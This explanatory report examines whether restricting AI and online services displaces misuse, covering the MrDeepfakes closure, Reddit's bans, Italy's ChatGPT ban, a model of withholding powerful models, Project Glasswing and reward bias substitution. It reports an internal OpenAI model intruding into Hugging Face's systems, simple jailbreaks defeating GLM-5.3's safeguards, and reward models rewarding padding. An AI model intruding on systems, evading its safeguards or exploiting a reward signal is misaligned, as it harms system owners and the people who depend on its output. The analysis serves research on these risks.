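A user refused by one chatbot may try another, whether that user is a clinic technician or a criminal. How much risk a restriction shifts depends on how many people do this and where they go. No published study appears to have followed refused users from one chatbot to the next. The closest evidence comes from closed forums, a national ban on ChatGPT, new rules for AI companions and research on crime.

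### Telling the outcomes apart

When a company restricts a service, some users give up the restricted activity and others continue it on a different service. Misuse can also decline on services the company does not control, which criminologists call diffusion of benefits. This could happen with chatbots if people refused by one assume that the rest will refuse too, or if other companies copy the restriction.

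A company's own records look the same whether restricted users stop or move to another provider, so researchers need counts of misuse from the services people might move to, before and after the restriction. They also need counts from a similar service that the restriction does not affect, to estimate what would have happened anyway. If misuse of the alternatives rises relative to that comparison, some misuse has probably moved there. If it falls, the restriction has probably reduced misuse on those services too. If it stays level, the users have either stopped or moved to services the researchers did not count.

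Even accurate counts do not show who caused an increase. A forum may grow after a rival closes because the rival's users arrive, because news of the closure attracts newcomers, or because its existing members post more. To tell these apart, researchers have to follow individuals, for example by matching usernames or asking volunteers to share their browsing records. Some users may also get around the restriction and stay, but they will seem to have stopped if they hide their location or open a new account.

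### Did deepfakes move when MrDeepfakes closed?

MrDeepfakes was one of the best-known websites for sexual deepfakes, realistic fake images and videos of people who had not consented to them. It opened in 2018, a week after Reddit banned a forum on the same subject. On 28 April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish such images and requires platforms to remove them on request. MrDeepfakes closed a week later, and its operators said a critical service provider had cut it off.

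Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, treated the vote and the closure as a single event. They measured activity until the end of September on three other sites: the anonymous message board 4chan and two they left unnamed to avoid sending them visitors.

They used the synthetic control method to estimate what would have happened without the event. For each deepfake section, they built a weighted mix of other pornographic sections on the same site that matched its trend before 28 April. The estimated effect is the gap between the real section and the mix after that date. They then repeated the calculation on the other sections, as if the event had targeted those, to see how easily such a gap could arise by chance.

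| Site and section | Extra posts per week | Extra newly active contributors per week |
|---|---|---|
| Website A, fakes and deepfakes | 737 | 111 |
| Website B, AI-generated | 103 | 11 |
| Website B, fakes | 17 (may be chance) | No reliable estimate |
| Website B, celebrities | −65 (may be chance) | No reliable estimate |
| 4chan, adult requests | 3,294 | Unknown, as users are anonymous |

In a sample of 1,000 opening posts from the 4chan section, 86.1% asked for sexual deepfakes, often of the poster's wife, girlfriend, colleague or classmate. The 4chan estimate is the least certain. The test could compare only ten sections, so even the largest gap among them had a one in ten chance of arising by luck. The site had also been offline for most of the two weeks before the vote.

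Activity on these sites clearly did not collapse, but it is less clear that the growth came from MrDeepfakes. Over the 23 weeks after the vote, Website A gained about 2,560 more newly active contributors than expected, but MrDeepfakes had only ever had 1,880 contributors. MrDeepfakes' 48,734 posts over seven years averaged about 130 a week, while Website A alone gained 737 a week. MrDeepfakes was probably busier towards the end, and some people who had only watched may have started posting. Even so, its users cannot easily account for all the growth.

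Website A's growth also began in mid-March, six weeks before the vote. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro suggest that users anticipated the law or reacted to a British online safety deadline on 16 March. Improvements in tools for making deepfakes could also explain the growth, since they would raise activity in the deepfake sections without affecting the ordinary pornography used for comparison.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the event redistributed activity across platforms. They counted posts and contributors without tracking individuals, so their data are stronger evidence that deepfakes kept growing elsewhere than that the same people moved. Any users who did move to Website A made things harder for victims, because that site appears to ignore requests to remove images, while Website B generally honours them. The event may also have had benefits elsewhere, since Civitai, an image-generation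 platform long associated with sexual deepfakes, changed its policies in anticipation of closer scrutiny.

### Did the same people move from Reddit to Voat?

Reddit's bans offer better evidence about individuals. In June 2015 Reddit closed FatPeopleHate, a forum for mocking overweight people, and in September 2018 it closed GreatAwakening, a forum for the QAnon conspiracy theory. Members of both regrouped on Voat, a site that copied Reddit's design but had almost no moderation.

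Migration appears larger after the first ban when measured by activity. Ahmed (2026), in *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response*, compared the 90 days before and after each ban. Posts and other interactions rose from 180 to 46,750 in Voat's version of FatPeopleHate, and from 3,727 to 36,051 in its version of GreatAwakening. Ahmed warns that such a surge does not prove that identifiable users moved.

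*Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming* (Monti, Cinelli and colleagues, 2023) estimates what the members did. It assumes that identical usernames on Reddit and Voat belonged to the same person, and that any unusual surge of new Voat members after a ban came from Reddit. The table shows the paper's estimates. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the totals it reports.

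| What members did after the ban | FatPeopleHate | GreatAwakening |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed on Reddit and did not join Voat | 65% | 17% |
| Used both sites | about 15% | about 40% |
| Left Reddit for Voat | 4% | 32% |
| Left Reddit and did not join Voat | about 16% | about 10% |

FatPeopleHate therefore lost a much smaller share of its members to Voat than GreatAwakening did, even though it produced the larger surge there. Most FatPeopleHate members stayed on Reddit. Some tried to rebuild the forum, but Reddit quickly closed more than 99 replacements. Among the FatPeopleHate members whom Monti and colleagues could match by username and who still used Reddit, only 6% took part in a similar forum there. In the equivalent group from GreatAwakening, 70% went to The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump.

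The matched users generally posted less on Voat than they had on Reddit, though GreatAwakening members who had left Reddit completely posted about as much as before. But the average share of toxic messages rose from 21% to 30% for GreatAwakening members and from 29% to 36% for FatPeopleHate members. At those rates, each group would post fewer toxic messages only if its total posting fell by more than 30% for GreatAwakening or 19% for FatPeopleHate.

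The newcomers also affected people who had joined Voat for other reasons. *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities* (Tomašević, Vranić et al., 2025) studied six of its general-interest forums, including those for gaming, technology and funny posts, and found that average toxicity there doubled. In most periods, 60–80% of active users had arrived since the latest major Reddit ban. Few of these newcomers became central members, so they seem to have changed the forums mainly through their numbers.

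A restriction on one site seems to have harmed bystanders on another, but the evidence has gaps. Tomašević and colleagues counted everyone who arrived after a ban as a newcomer, including people who had never belonged to a banned forum. Voat advertised its lack of moderation, so it might have become more hostile even without the bans. There were also few bystanders. The number of active users who had been in these forums since before the latest ban fell from about 800 a month in 2015 to about 200 by 2020, while Reddit's forum for funny posts alone averaged 250,000 active users a month. Earlier research that Monti and colleagues cite found that users who stayed on Reddit after the 2015 bans used much less hate speech. The bans may well have reduced harm overall while making Voat worse.

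### What if there is nowhere else to go?

On 1 April 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for four weeks, citing privacy concerns. According to Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, Italians had no other general-purpose chatbot because Google, Meta and Anthropic had not yet released theirs there. They checked only those three companies, so they could have missed a substitute. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) notes that GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also used OpenAI's technology, remained available.

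Many people in Italy seem to have got round the ban. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compares Italy with a synthetic control built from other European Union countries. Italians made more Google searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country. They also used Tor bridges more. These are unlisted entry points to an anonymity network that are hard to block.

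Kreitmeir and Raschky also compared programmers in Italy with those in Austria and France, using public records from GitHub, a website for sharing code. In the first two working days of the ban, Italian programmers were about half as likely as usual to release a new version of their software. Releases then recovered, and Kreitmeir and Raschky think the programmers had lost time finding ways round the ban. The drop appeared only among users who listed an employer or other organisation, and broader measures of output showed no clear change.

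Bonabi and colleagues studied a longer period and a larger group, 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal. They estimate that Italian programmers produced 6.4% less during the ban. Output fell by 15.2% among the quarter who had joined GitHub most recently, while more experienced users showed no clear change. The researchers found no sign that many people had switched to Copilot, because output fell by similar amounts in programming languages that Copilot supported and in those it did not.

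These results suggest that some Italians used AI less and others kept using ChatGPT through a VPN, but neither study observed which tools individuals used. The ban did little for the privacy of people who got around it, since they still sent their questions to OpenAI. But a VPN would not help if a chatbot refused the same request in every country, so a refusal may be harder to evade than a national ban.

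### What do users lose by moving?

People who use an AI companion, a chatbot that acts as a friend or partner, have more to lose by changing services than people who use a chatbot to write code. In April 2026, five Chinese state agencies issued rules for services that simulate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. The rules forbid providers from inducing emotional dependence, ban virtual partners and relatives for minors, and require providers to respond when users appear to be at risk. Before the rules took effect on 15 July, several large providers restricted or withdrew companions that their users had created, while other services adjusted and kept operating.

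*When AI Companions Disappear* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 89 posts, 1,425 comments and 2,005 replies on the Chinese social network RedNote. Some users kept their old accounts, hoping their companions would return. Others copied chat histories and personality descriptions to another service, rebuilt their companions on their own computers, or stopped putting effort into the relationship. Copying the records often failed to bring back the companion they knew, and one user felt that the version on the new platform was someone else.

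The study describes these reactions but does not estimate how common each was. Its search terms included phrases about exporting chats and reviving companions, so it would rarely have picked up people who quietly stopped. Yuan and colleagues caution that they cannot tell whether the rules caused any particular provider's decision.

Users who moved to another Chinese service remained under the same national rules, so their new provider was not necessarily less careful. Someone who runs an AI companion on their own computer may have no provider, and so nobody to notice a crisis. The equipment and skill required will deter most people, but those most attached to a companion have the strongest reason to try. If they succeed, the rules will have removed a safeguard from some of the users they were meant to protect.

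### Does blocked crime move elsewhere?

Criminologists have studied displacement for decades. Many people assume that a burglar who meets a stronger lock will break into the house next door. Guerette and Bowers (2009) tested this idea in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* by reviewing 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which makes particular crimes harder, riskier or less rewarding.

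The evaluations contained 574 checks for side effects. Displacement appeared in 26% of them and a spread of benefits in 27%. The 26% is the share of checks that found any signs of displacement, not the share of prevented crimes that moved. In 13 studies with enough data to compare the amounts, displacement to nearby areas was on average smaller than the reduction in crime in the target area.

Crime can also shift to other times, targets or tactics. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* breaks the review's results down by type. Displacement to another place appeared in 23% of the checks for it, to another time in 36%, to another target in 33%, and to other tactics in 22%. Rewording a refused request until a chatbot answers would be a change of tactics, but only 49 checks looked for that type.

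The same guide explains why displacement often does not happen. Someone who occasionally steals from the local supermarket is unlikely to travel across town when the shop improves its security. Offenders also prefer places and methods they know, and a new crime may not be worth the extra risk. Career criminals, people with addictions and those who depend on the money are more likely to persist. When Sweden introduced new identity checks for cheques, cheque fraud fell sharply, with no sign that offenders had turned to other crimes.

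Benefits can spread because offenders do not know exactly where a measure applies. If police install cameras in one car park, thieves may avoid the next one too, in case it also has them. A person refused by one chatbot might similarly assume that others will refuse, but can check by trying another one for a few seconds.

These findings are a rough guide. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *About the Data Presented in Table 1* explains that reviewers recorded whether the evidence was "consistent with" displacement, and that many of the original studies were too weak to show whether displacement had occurred. Researchers can also miss displacement when offenders move to another jurisdiction or switch to crimes that are harder to detect, such as internet fraud. The review still gives good reason to reject the claim that blocked crime is always displaced.

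### How can researchers measure displacement?

Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects*, introduced the weighted displacement quotient. It divides the change in crime in a neighbouring area by the change in the target area, after measuring both against a control area. The formula, as given in the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Formulas for the WDQ and TNE to Measure Displacement and Diffusion*, is:

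Quotient = (D₂/C₂ − D₁/C₁) ÷ (R₂/C₂ − R₁/C₁)

R is the number of crimes in the target area, D the number in the neighbouring area and C the number in the control area. The subscript 1 means before the measure and 2 means after it.

Suppose an image generator starts blocking requests for sexual deepfakes, and investigators can trace each deepfake they find to the service that made it. Blocked users are most likely to switch to a second generator and unlikely to switch to a third, which serves a different country and language.

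| Service | Deepfakes per month before | Deepfakes per month after | Ratio to control before | Ratio to control after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted generator | 400 | 120 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Likely substitute | 200 | 420 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Control | 500 | 600 | 1 | 1 |

The ratio rose by 0.3 at the substitute and fell by 0.6 at the restricted generator. Dividing the first change by the second gives −0.5, so about half of the reduction reappeared at the substitute.

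Deepfakes rose by a fifth at the control, which suggests that the problem was growing anyway. At that rate, without the block, the restricted generator would have produced about 480 deepfakes and the substitute about 240. The block therefore prevented 360 at the first and added 180 at the second, a net reduction of 180. The raw counts, which show 280 fewer deepfakes at the restricted generator and 220 more at the substitute, would have put displacement at almost 80% rather than 50%.

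A quotient between 0 and −1 means some harm moved but the measure still reduced the total. A quotient below −1 means the displaced harm exceeds the reduction. If the measure worked in the target area, a positive quotient means the benefit spread beyond it. For example, the quotient would have been about +0.17 if the substitute's count had fallen to 180. Removing the minus sign from a negative quotient gives an estimate of the displaced share in the earlier formula for net reduction in harm, but the quotient does not measure whether the displaced harm is more severe.

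The method has produced encouraging results for real neighbourhoods. In a project in Lancashire, England, recorded crime fell from 207 to 110 in the target area and from 178 to 157 in the surrounding area, while it rose from 308 to 318 in the control area. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Illustration of the Use of the GE, NE, WDQ, and TNE* gives a quotient of 0.411, but these counts produce about 0.26. Either figure means that the benefit spread to the surrounding area, and the paper's estimate of 131 crimes prevented in total is correct.

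The quotient is harder to apply to AI because a chatbot's users can move to any service they can reach, whereas a neighbourhood has a limited number of streets around it. If researchers leave out the service that most users move to, they may miss the displacement. If some blocked users move to the control service, its count will rise and distort every comparison. The quotient also becomes unstable when the restriction has little effect, because it then involves dividing by a number close to zero.

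### Is it easier to move online?

Distance and unfamiliarity do much to keep crime from moving. A burglar in a strange neighbourhood does not know the escape routes or when the residents are out. Someone refused by one chatbot can paste the same words into another without travelling or learning new skills. People can also tell each other which services are permissive. The displacement rates found in crime studies are therefore probably too low for determined misuse of chatbots, at least where an adequate substitute exists.

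Switching to another online service can still be difficult. The substitute may be less capable, require payment or verify users' identities. Running an open-weight model privately takes suitable hardware and some technical knowledge. An AI companion's memories are also difficult to move, which suggests that people will become less likely to switch as assistants accumulate more information about them. That could discourage people who misuse an assistant from moving elsewhere, but it could also keep legitimate users on a service that refuses them too often.

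Ease of switching is also only part of the explanation. Members of FatPeopleHate and the QAnon forum GreatAwakening could both open a Voat account in minutes, but the share who left Reddit for Voat was eight times as high for GreatAwakening. The two groups did not face quite the same choice, because Voat had grown by 2018 and already had QAnon forums. Monti and colleagues think GreatAwakening members' much stronger commitment to their forum explains much of the difference. Refusals may likewise be better at stopping people who misuse AI on a whim than people who make a living from it.

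AI companies could test whether restrictions send users to less careful providers if they shared data. Two competitors could each count requests for fraudulent emails before and after one of them tightened its filter, then compare the results with those from a service whose users had little reason to switch. Their combined records would still not include anyone who had started running a model at home.

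## Does withholding a powerful model delay attackers or defenders?

Withholding a model stops everyone from using it, including people who would have used it to find and fix security flaws. How long this delays attackers or defenders depends on how soon they can get something equally good. An intelligence agency might steal the model's weights or buy access through an intermediary, while a volunteer who maintains free software would probably have to wait for another company to release a similar model. If attackers usually find a substitute first, withholding the model delays defenders longer than it delays attackers. Daniel Commey's *Who Does Withholding Delay?* models this problem mathematically.

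### Who finds a substitute first?

Commey compares sophisticated attackers with the many independent organisations and volunteers who defend computer systems. Commey assumes each group finds an adequate substitute for the withheld model at a random time, with a chance that stays constant from month to month. The average wait in years is 1 divided by the annual rate. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 a year for attackers (S) and 0.70 for defenders (D), which give average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years.

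The model then adds up all the future time in which each group has the capability, giving later years less weight. The discount rate, r, sets how quickly that weight falls. A group that finds a substitute at time T has access from then on, and the weighted total of that time is e^(−rT)/r. Since T is random, Commey takes the average. When the rate is constant, the average of e^(−rT) is rate/(rate + r), which gives:

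Discounted access = rate ÷ (r × (rate + r))

With r = 0.1, immediate release would give each group 10, the value of having the model from the first day onwards. If the model is withheld, attackers get 0.95 ÷ (0.1 × 1.05), or 9.05, and defenders get 0.70 ÷ (0.1 × 0.80), or 8.75. Withholding it therefore delays both groups, but defenders lose 1.25, about 30% more than the 0.95 that attackers lose.

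For any discount rate r, the formula gives a higher result for a higher S or D, so restriction gives attackers an access advantage exactly when S is greater than D. The discount rate affects only the size of the advantage. With Commey's choice of r = 0.35, the formula gives 2.09 for attackers and 1.90 for defenders, out of a possible 2.86.

If the model is equally useful to both groups, release gives the greater benefit at any given date to the group less likely to have found a substitute by then. At Commey's rates, 39% of attackers and 50% of defenders would still lack one after a year, so release would help defenders more. If defenders found substitutes much faster than attackers, with rates of 1.5 and 0.2, 22% of defenders and 82% of attackers would still lack one, so release would mostly help attackers.

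### When does a head start work?

In Commey's version of defender-first access, the model becomes public after a fixed period, t. The head start works only if defenders put protection in place before that period ends and before attackers find a substitute.

Suppose defenders complete their protection at a rate of m a year. The probability density of their finishing at a given moment x is m × e^(−mx), and the chance that attackers still have no substitute by then is e^(−Sx). Multiplying the two and adding up the results over the whole period gives:

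Chance of success = m/(m + S) × (1 − e^(−(m + S)t))

The first part is the chance that defenders would win a race with no time limit, and the second allows for the deadline.

| Case | Defenders' rate (m) | Attackers' rate (S) | Head start (t) | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow defenders, fast attackers | 0.5 | 4 | 1 year | 11% |
| The same, with no deadline | 0.5 | 4 | Unlimited | 11% |
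| Commey's baseline rates | 2.5 | 0.95 | 1 year | 70% |
| Baseline rates, short head start | 2.5 | 0.95 | 2 weeks | 9% |

In the first case, attackers need three months on average to find a substitute and defenders need two years to make repairs, so extending the deadline achieves almost nothing. Faster repairs would help much more. If defenders made repairs as quickly as attackers found substitutes, the chance of success would rise to about 50%.

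### Why might withholding still be better?

Neither result shows that a developer should release a model. The comparison of S and D leaves out casual attackers, who lack the money or skill to find a substitute. Release is irreversible, and it may give these attackers the whole capability at once.

Developers can also release weights with safeguards. Sophisticated attackers can remove these, but many amateurs will not. Commey assumes that safeguards deter 62% of casual misuse and make the model 13% less useful for defence. Under those assumptions, safeguards may be worth having even though they can be removed.

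Commey combines these considerations in a larger model with four policies: permanent control, defender-first access, immediate release with safeguards, and immediate release with minimal restrictions. At the baseline rates, attackers find substitutes faster than defenders do, yet the best policy is 1.72 years of defender-first access, which does slightly better than immediate release with safeguards.

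Commey then tried 2,048 other combinations of assumptions. Release with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, defender-first access in 31.3%, permanent control in 18.3% and minimally restricted release in 6.8%. Permanent control was best in 2.5% of combinations where casual misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2% where it was in the highest quarter. Commey chose the ranges for illustration, so none of these percentages is a probability. Widening all the ranges raised permanent control's share to 32.3%, and narrowing them cut it to 7.7%.

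### Who got Claude Mythos Preview?

In April 2026, Anthropic put defender-first access into practice by giving its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing. The model could find flaws in software and build exploits, the programs that use a flaw to break in. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* names Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the members, alongside more than 40 others. The programmer Simon Willison supported the restriction at the time, noting in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026) that the model had already found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

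Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports that Anthropic later invited about 150 more organisations. In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing with its vetting scheme for security workers and created three levels of access, according to Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. Defenders outside these schemes could use Claude Fable 5, but its filter often blocked cybersecurity questions.

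But people can benefit from a model they are not allowed to use. Anthropic did its own searches for flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse, and reported them to the volunteers and companies that maintain it. By November, Anthropic had sent reports to 680 projects. A small hospital that uses one of these programs benefits when a flaw is fixed, even if it can't use Mythos itself.

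### How many flaws did defenders fix?

Only part of Glasswing's effect is public. As Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out, nobody outside can count the flaws that companies such as Microsoft find and quietly repair in their own products. For open-source software, Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard, which gave these figures on 2 November:

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
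| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

Not all reports went through every stage. Anthropic sent 3,225 of them to maintainers without the outside review, and some of these may be false alarms.

The security company VulnCheck counted far fewer repairs. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports its count of 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, with another 4,866 reported to maintainers. Cornelißen explains that the 629 figure is higher because it includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a repair, whether or not they replied to Anthropic. 629 is therefore the better measure of patches, but it is still only about one in eight reported flaws.

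These counts give a rough estimate of m. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of patches for 97, according to the dashboard text quoted by Openwall (2026). Maintainers patched 532 more between then and 2 November. Even if all 532 had been reported by May, maintainers would have fixed only 35% of the flaws unpatched in May in just over five months. This implies a rate of at most about 1 a year, well below the 2.5 in Commey's baseline. The rate for real flaws could be somewhat higher, because false alarms need no patch. But a patch protects only the people who install it, and the dashboard does not count installations.

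Finding flaws has become much faster than checking and repairing them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes the company's human reviewers as the bottleneck. The service sends findings straight to maintainers who ask for them, which moves the checking onto people who are often volunteers. Poireault writes that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports and had assessed 34 by early November. Stenberg judged that 19 were not vulnerabilities and confirmed six as minor.

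AI is also less reliable at repairing flaws than at finding them. *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, tested how well ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 could patch six serious flaws under a range of conditions. Both models had a low success rate. Their patches often closed only some of the routes an attacker could use, or changed how the program behaved. The researchers deliberately chose complex flaws, so the models may do better on routine ones, but a maintainer still has to check each patch.

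VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) presents the slow repairs as a failure of the programme. It reports that the ledger gained only 15 fixes between early September and early November, while duplicates rose from two to more than 1,650. It also reports that attackers had exploited just two of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. Attackers may have exploited so few flaws because most were of little use to them, or because defenders repaired the dangerous ones in time.

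### How long do flaws stay secret?

If one model can find a flaw, another can find it too. Anthropic gives maintainers time to repair a flaw before publishing the details. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced that this period would fall from 90 days to 30 for the more serious flaws and 45 for the rest, starting with reports made in January 2027. The company said it no longer expected a flaw to stay private for months because independent rediscovery was becoming more common.

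The shorter deadline could also shift risk. If maintainers have not repaired a flaw after 30 days, publishing it warns the software's users but also shows attackers where to look. If Anthropic waits longer, attackers with a similar model may find the flaw while users are still unaware of it. Anthropic says it will agree on longer periods for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure systems. It also includes a patch or temporary workaround with its reports where it can, which should reduce the number of flaws still open at the deadline.

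### How soon did comparable models appear?

In June 2026, when Mythos Preview was less than three months old, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued that progress in open-weight models had made the question of who should have access moot. This was premature, because the strongest open-weight model for hacking at the time, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, appeared to be behind Mythos Preview. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), likened its cyber capabilities to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February and which was weaker than Mythos Preview.

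The next version, GLM-5.3, came much closer to Mythos Preview. Z.ai released its weights less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the model built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques bypassed its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but they also acknowledge that the model can help defenders.

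If five months were the typical wait for a substitute, S would be 2.4 a year. With m at 1, maintainers would then have a 29% chance of repairing a given flaw before attackers have a comparable model, even with no other deadline. This suggests that Glasswing's head start was too short for maintainers to repair most of the open-source flaws it uncovered, although one model's release cannot establish a rate, and some attackers may have found a substitute earlier by other means.

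The head start may be shorter next time. The gap in cyber capabilities was six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, but AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has since measured it at four to seven months.

Z.ai also gave defenders a head start. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, it released the weights after two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners. Two weeks is long enough to test a model, but at Commey's baseline rates, defenders would have only a 9% chance of having protection in place by then.

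None of this shows how much damage followed. According to the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, cited by Blanco, nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, more than a month after its release. Attackers rarely reveal which model they used, so the lack of public reports is weak evidence that no such attacks happened, but it is still a reason not to equate access to a capable model with harm.

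If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview without restrictions in April, attackers would have had it before maintainers had patched most of these 629 flaws and before Glasswing's members had used it on their own software. So withholding it probably protected some people. Most of the reported flaws were still open when GLM-5.3 arrived, but they would have been open in April too. Withholding the model made the later harm worse only if defenders outside the programme missed out on more repairs than those inside it gained, and there are no figures for either.

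### Can a developer remove the dangerous skill instead?

Moonshot, another Chinese company, took a different approach with its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, removing material about cyberattacks from the training data. The previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 32% in a CAISI test of building exploits, higher than GLM-5.2.

Removing such material may leave much of the skill in place. A model may be able to use its general knowledge of programming to work out what is missing, and a developer could not remove that knowledge without making the model worse at writing software.

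This approach can be harder to undo than a trained refusal, which is often easy to remove from an open-weight model. Restoring missing knowledge requires suitable data and further training, which may be enough to stop an amateur. However, defenders need much of the same knowledge to recognise an attack, so they lose some of the model's help too. In Commey's terms, the change makes the model less useful to both groups, and it favours defence only if attackers lose more. A single score on a hacking test cannot show which group loses more.

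### What do people lose while a model is withheld?

Besides repairing software, people might have used a withheld model for research or run it on their own computers to keep sensitive data private. The assumed benefits of wider access affected Commey's results more than the assumed speed at which attackers find substitutes. The share of combinations that favoured permanent control fell from 31.5% in the lowest quarter of assumed benefits to 6.5% in the highest. For attackers' speed, the share fell from 25.3% in the slowest quarter to 12.9% in the fastest.

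Withholding a model hurts defenders only to the extent that they could have used it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* notes that Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights in July 2026 but recommended running it on at least 64 specialised processors. A hospital or a volunteer maintainer is unlikely to have these, whereas a state agency probably does. Releasing the weights of such a model could therefore help well-funded attackers sooner than small defenders. When Commey added delays of this kind to the baseline, releasing the model immediately with safeguards beat giving defenders access first only if defenders could use it sooner than sophisticated attackers could.

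For some defenders, a less capable model that they control is good enough. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, reported that an autonomous agent had broken into parts of its systems. Commercial models refused to analyse the records of the attack, so Hugging Face staff ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines to analyse more than 17,000 logged events. OpenAI later identified the main source of the intrusion as an internal research model that it had been testing with reduced safeguards, so the model caused harm even though it had been withheld from the public.

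Developers do not bear most of the opportunity cost. A company that sells access to a model profits from being its only supplier, whether or not defenders use the delay, and Commey warns that it may therefore restrict access more than is good for society. A company may also restrict access too little, giving a model away to undercut a competitor or make its own technology the standard, while the victims of misuse bear the losses.

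## Can training against one fault produce another?

Unlike limits on release, training changes a model's behaviour. A developer who finds that a model flatters its users or writes too much can retrain it with lower scores for answers that have that fault. This usually reduces the fault, but may produce another. The same users often suffer from both, so the result can resemble what climate researchers call rebounding vulnerability.

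To show that penalizing one fault has produced another, researchers have to measure both faults and compare the model with a similar one trained without the penalty. Otherwise they can't tell whether the second fault would have grown anyway.

### How does a reward model steer training?

A reward model learns to stand in for human judgement. People compare pairs of answers to the same question, and the model learns to give higher scores to the answers they preferred.

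Training then pushes the language model towards high-scoring answers, but developers keep it fairly close to its starting behaviour, because a model trained on the score alone can drift into nonsense that happens to score well. In the ideal case, training produces this result:

New probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(score ÷ β)

The number β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its original behavior. Suppose that before training, a model is equally likely to give either of two answers, which score 3 and 2. If β is 1, training makes the higher-scoring answer e (about 2.7) times as likely as the other, so the model gives it 73% of the time. If β is 0.5, that answer becomes about 7.4 times as likely as the other, and the model gives it 88% of the time.

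Training reinforces whatever behaviour earns points, including behaviour that should not earn them. A reward model is trained on which answers people prefer, without their reasons. If people prefer thorough answers and these tend to be long, the reward model may learn to give points for length, and the language model then learns to pad its answers. The developer can deduct points for length, but this may also make answers less thorough.

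Suppose a careful answer is 200 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write) and scores 10, while a blunt answer is 120 tokens long and scores 8. If the developer deducts 4 points per 100 tokens, the careful answer drops to 2 and the blunt one to 3.2. Training now favours blunt answers, although the developer only wanted shorter ones.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) defines the problem in its title as a correction to one bias that redirects training onto related features. The paper cites Li and colleagues, who had described a similar problem in image recognition, a "whac-a-mole dilemma" in which correcting one shortcut strengthens others.

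### What are the possible outcomes?

Lamparth and colleagues classify corrections by whether the real quality of the answers changed and whether any other spurious feature changed. A feature is spurious if knowing it doesn't help predict quality once the other features are known.

| Real quality | Other spurious features stay the same | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
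| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

Overcorrection can happen because some questions need a long answer, and a model that is no longer rewarded for length may leave out things the user needed. A correction can also have no effect, typically because the model's behaviour hardly depended on the feature.

Contaminated success is the easiest outcome to mistake for complete success. A model might become briefer and more accurate but also slightly more flattering, and the overall improvement would hide the flattery. Correcting the flattery could then have side effects of its own.

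The outcome can also depend on whose judgements a developer uses to estimate the bias. The same correction method may succeed with human judgements but fail with another model's.

### Does penalising length make a model overconfident?

To test whether substitution happens in practice, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, using a larger reward model called Skywork. They deducted 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens and ran the training four times at each setting, which makes it less likely that one unusual run skewed the results.

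| Measure | No penalty | Heaviest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of answers | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average confidence the model stated | 80% | 84% |
| How well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on trivia questions, answered freely | 56% | 41% |

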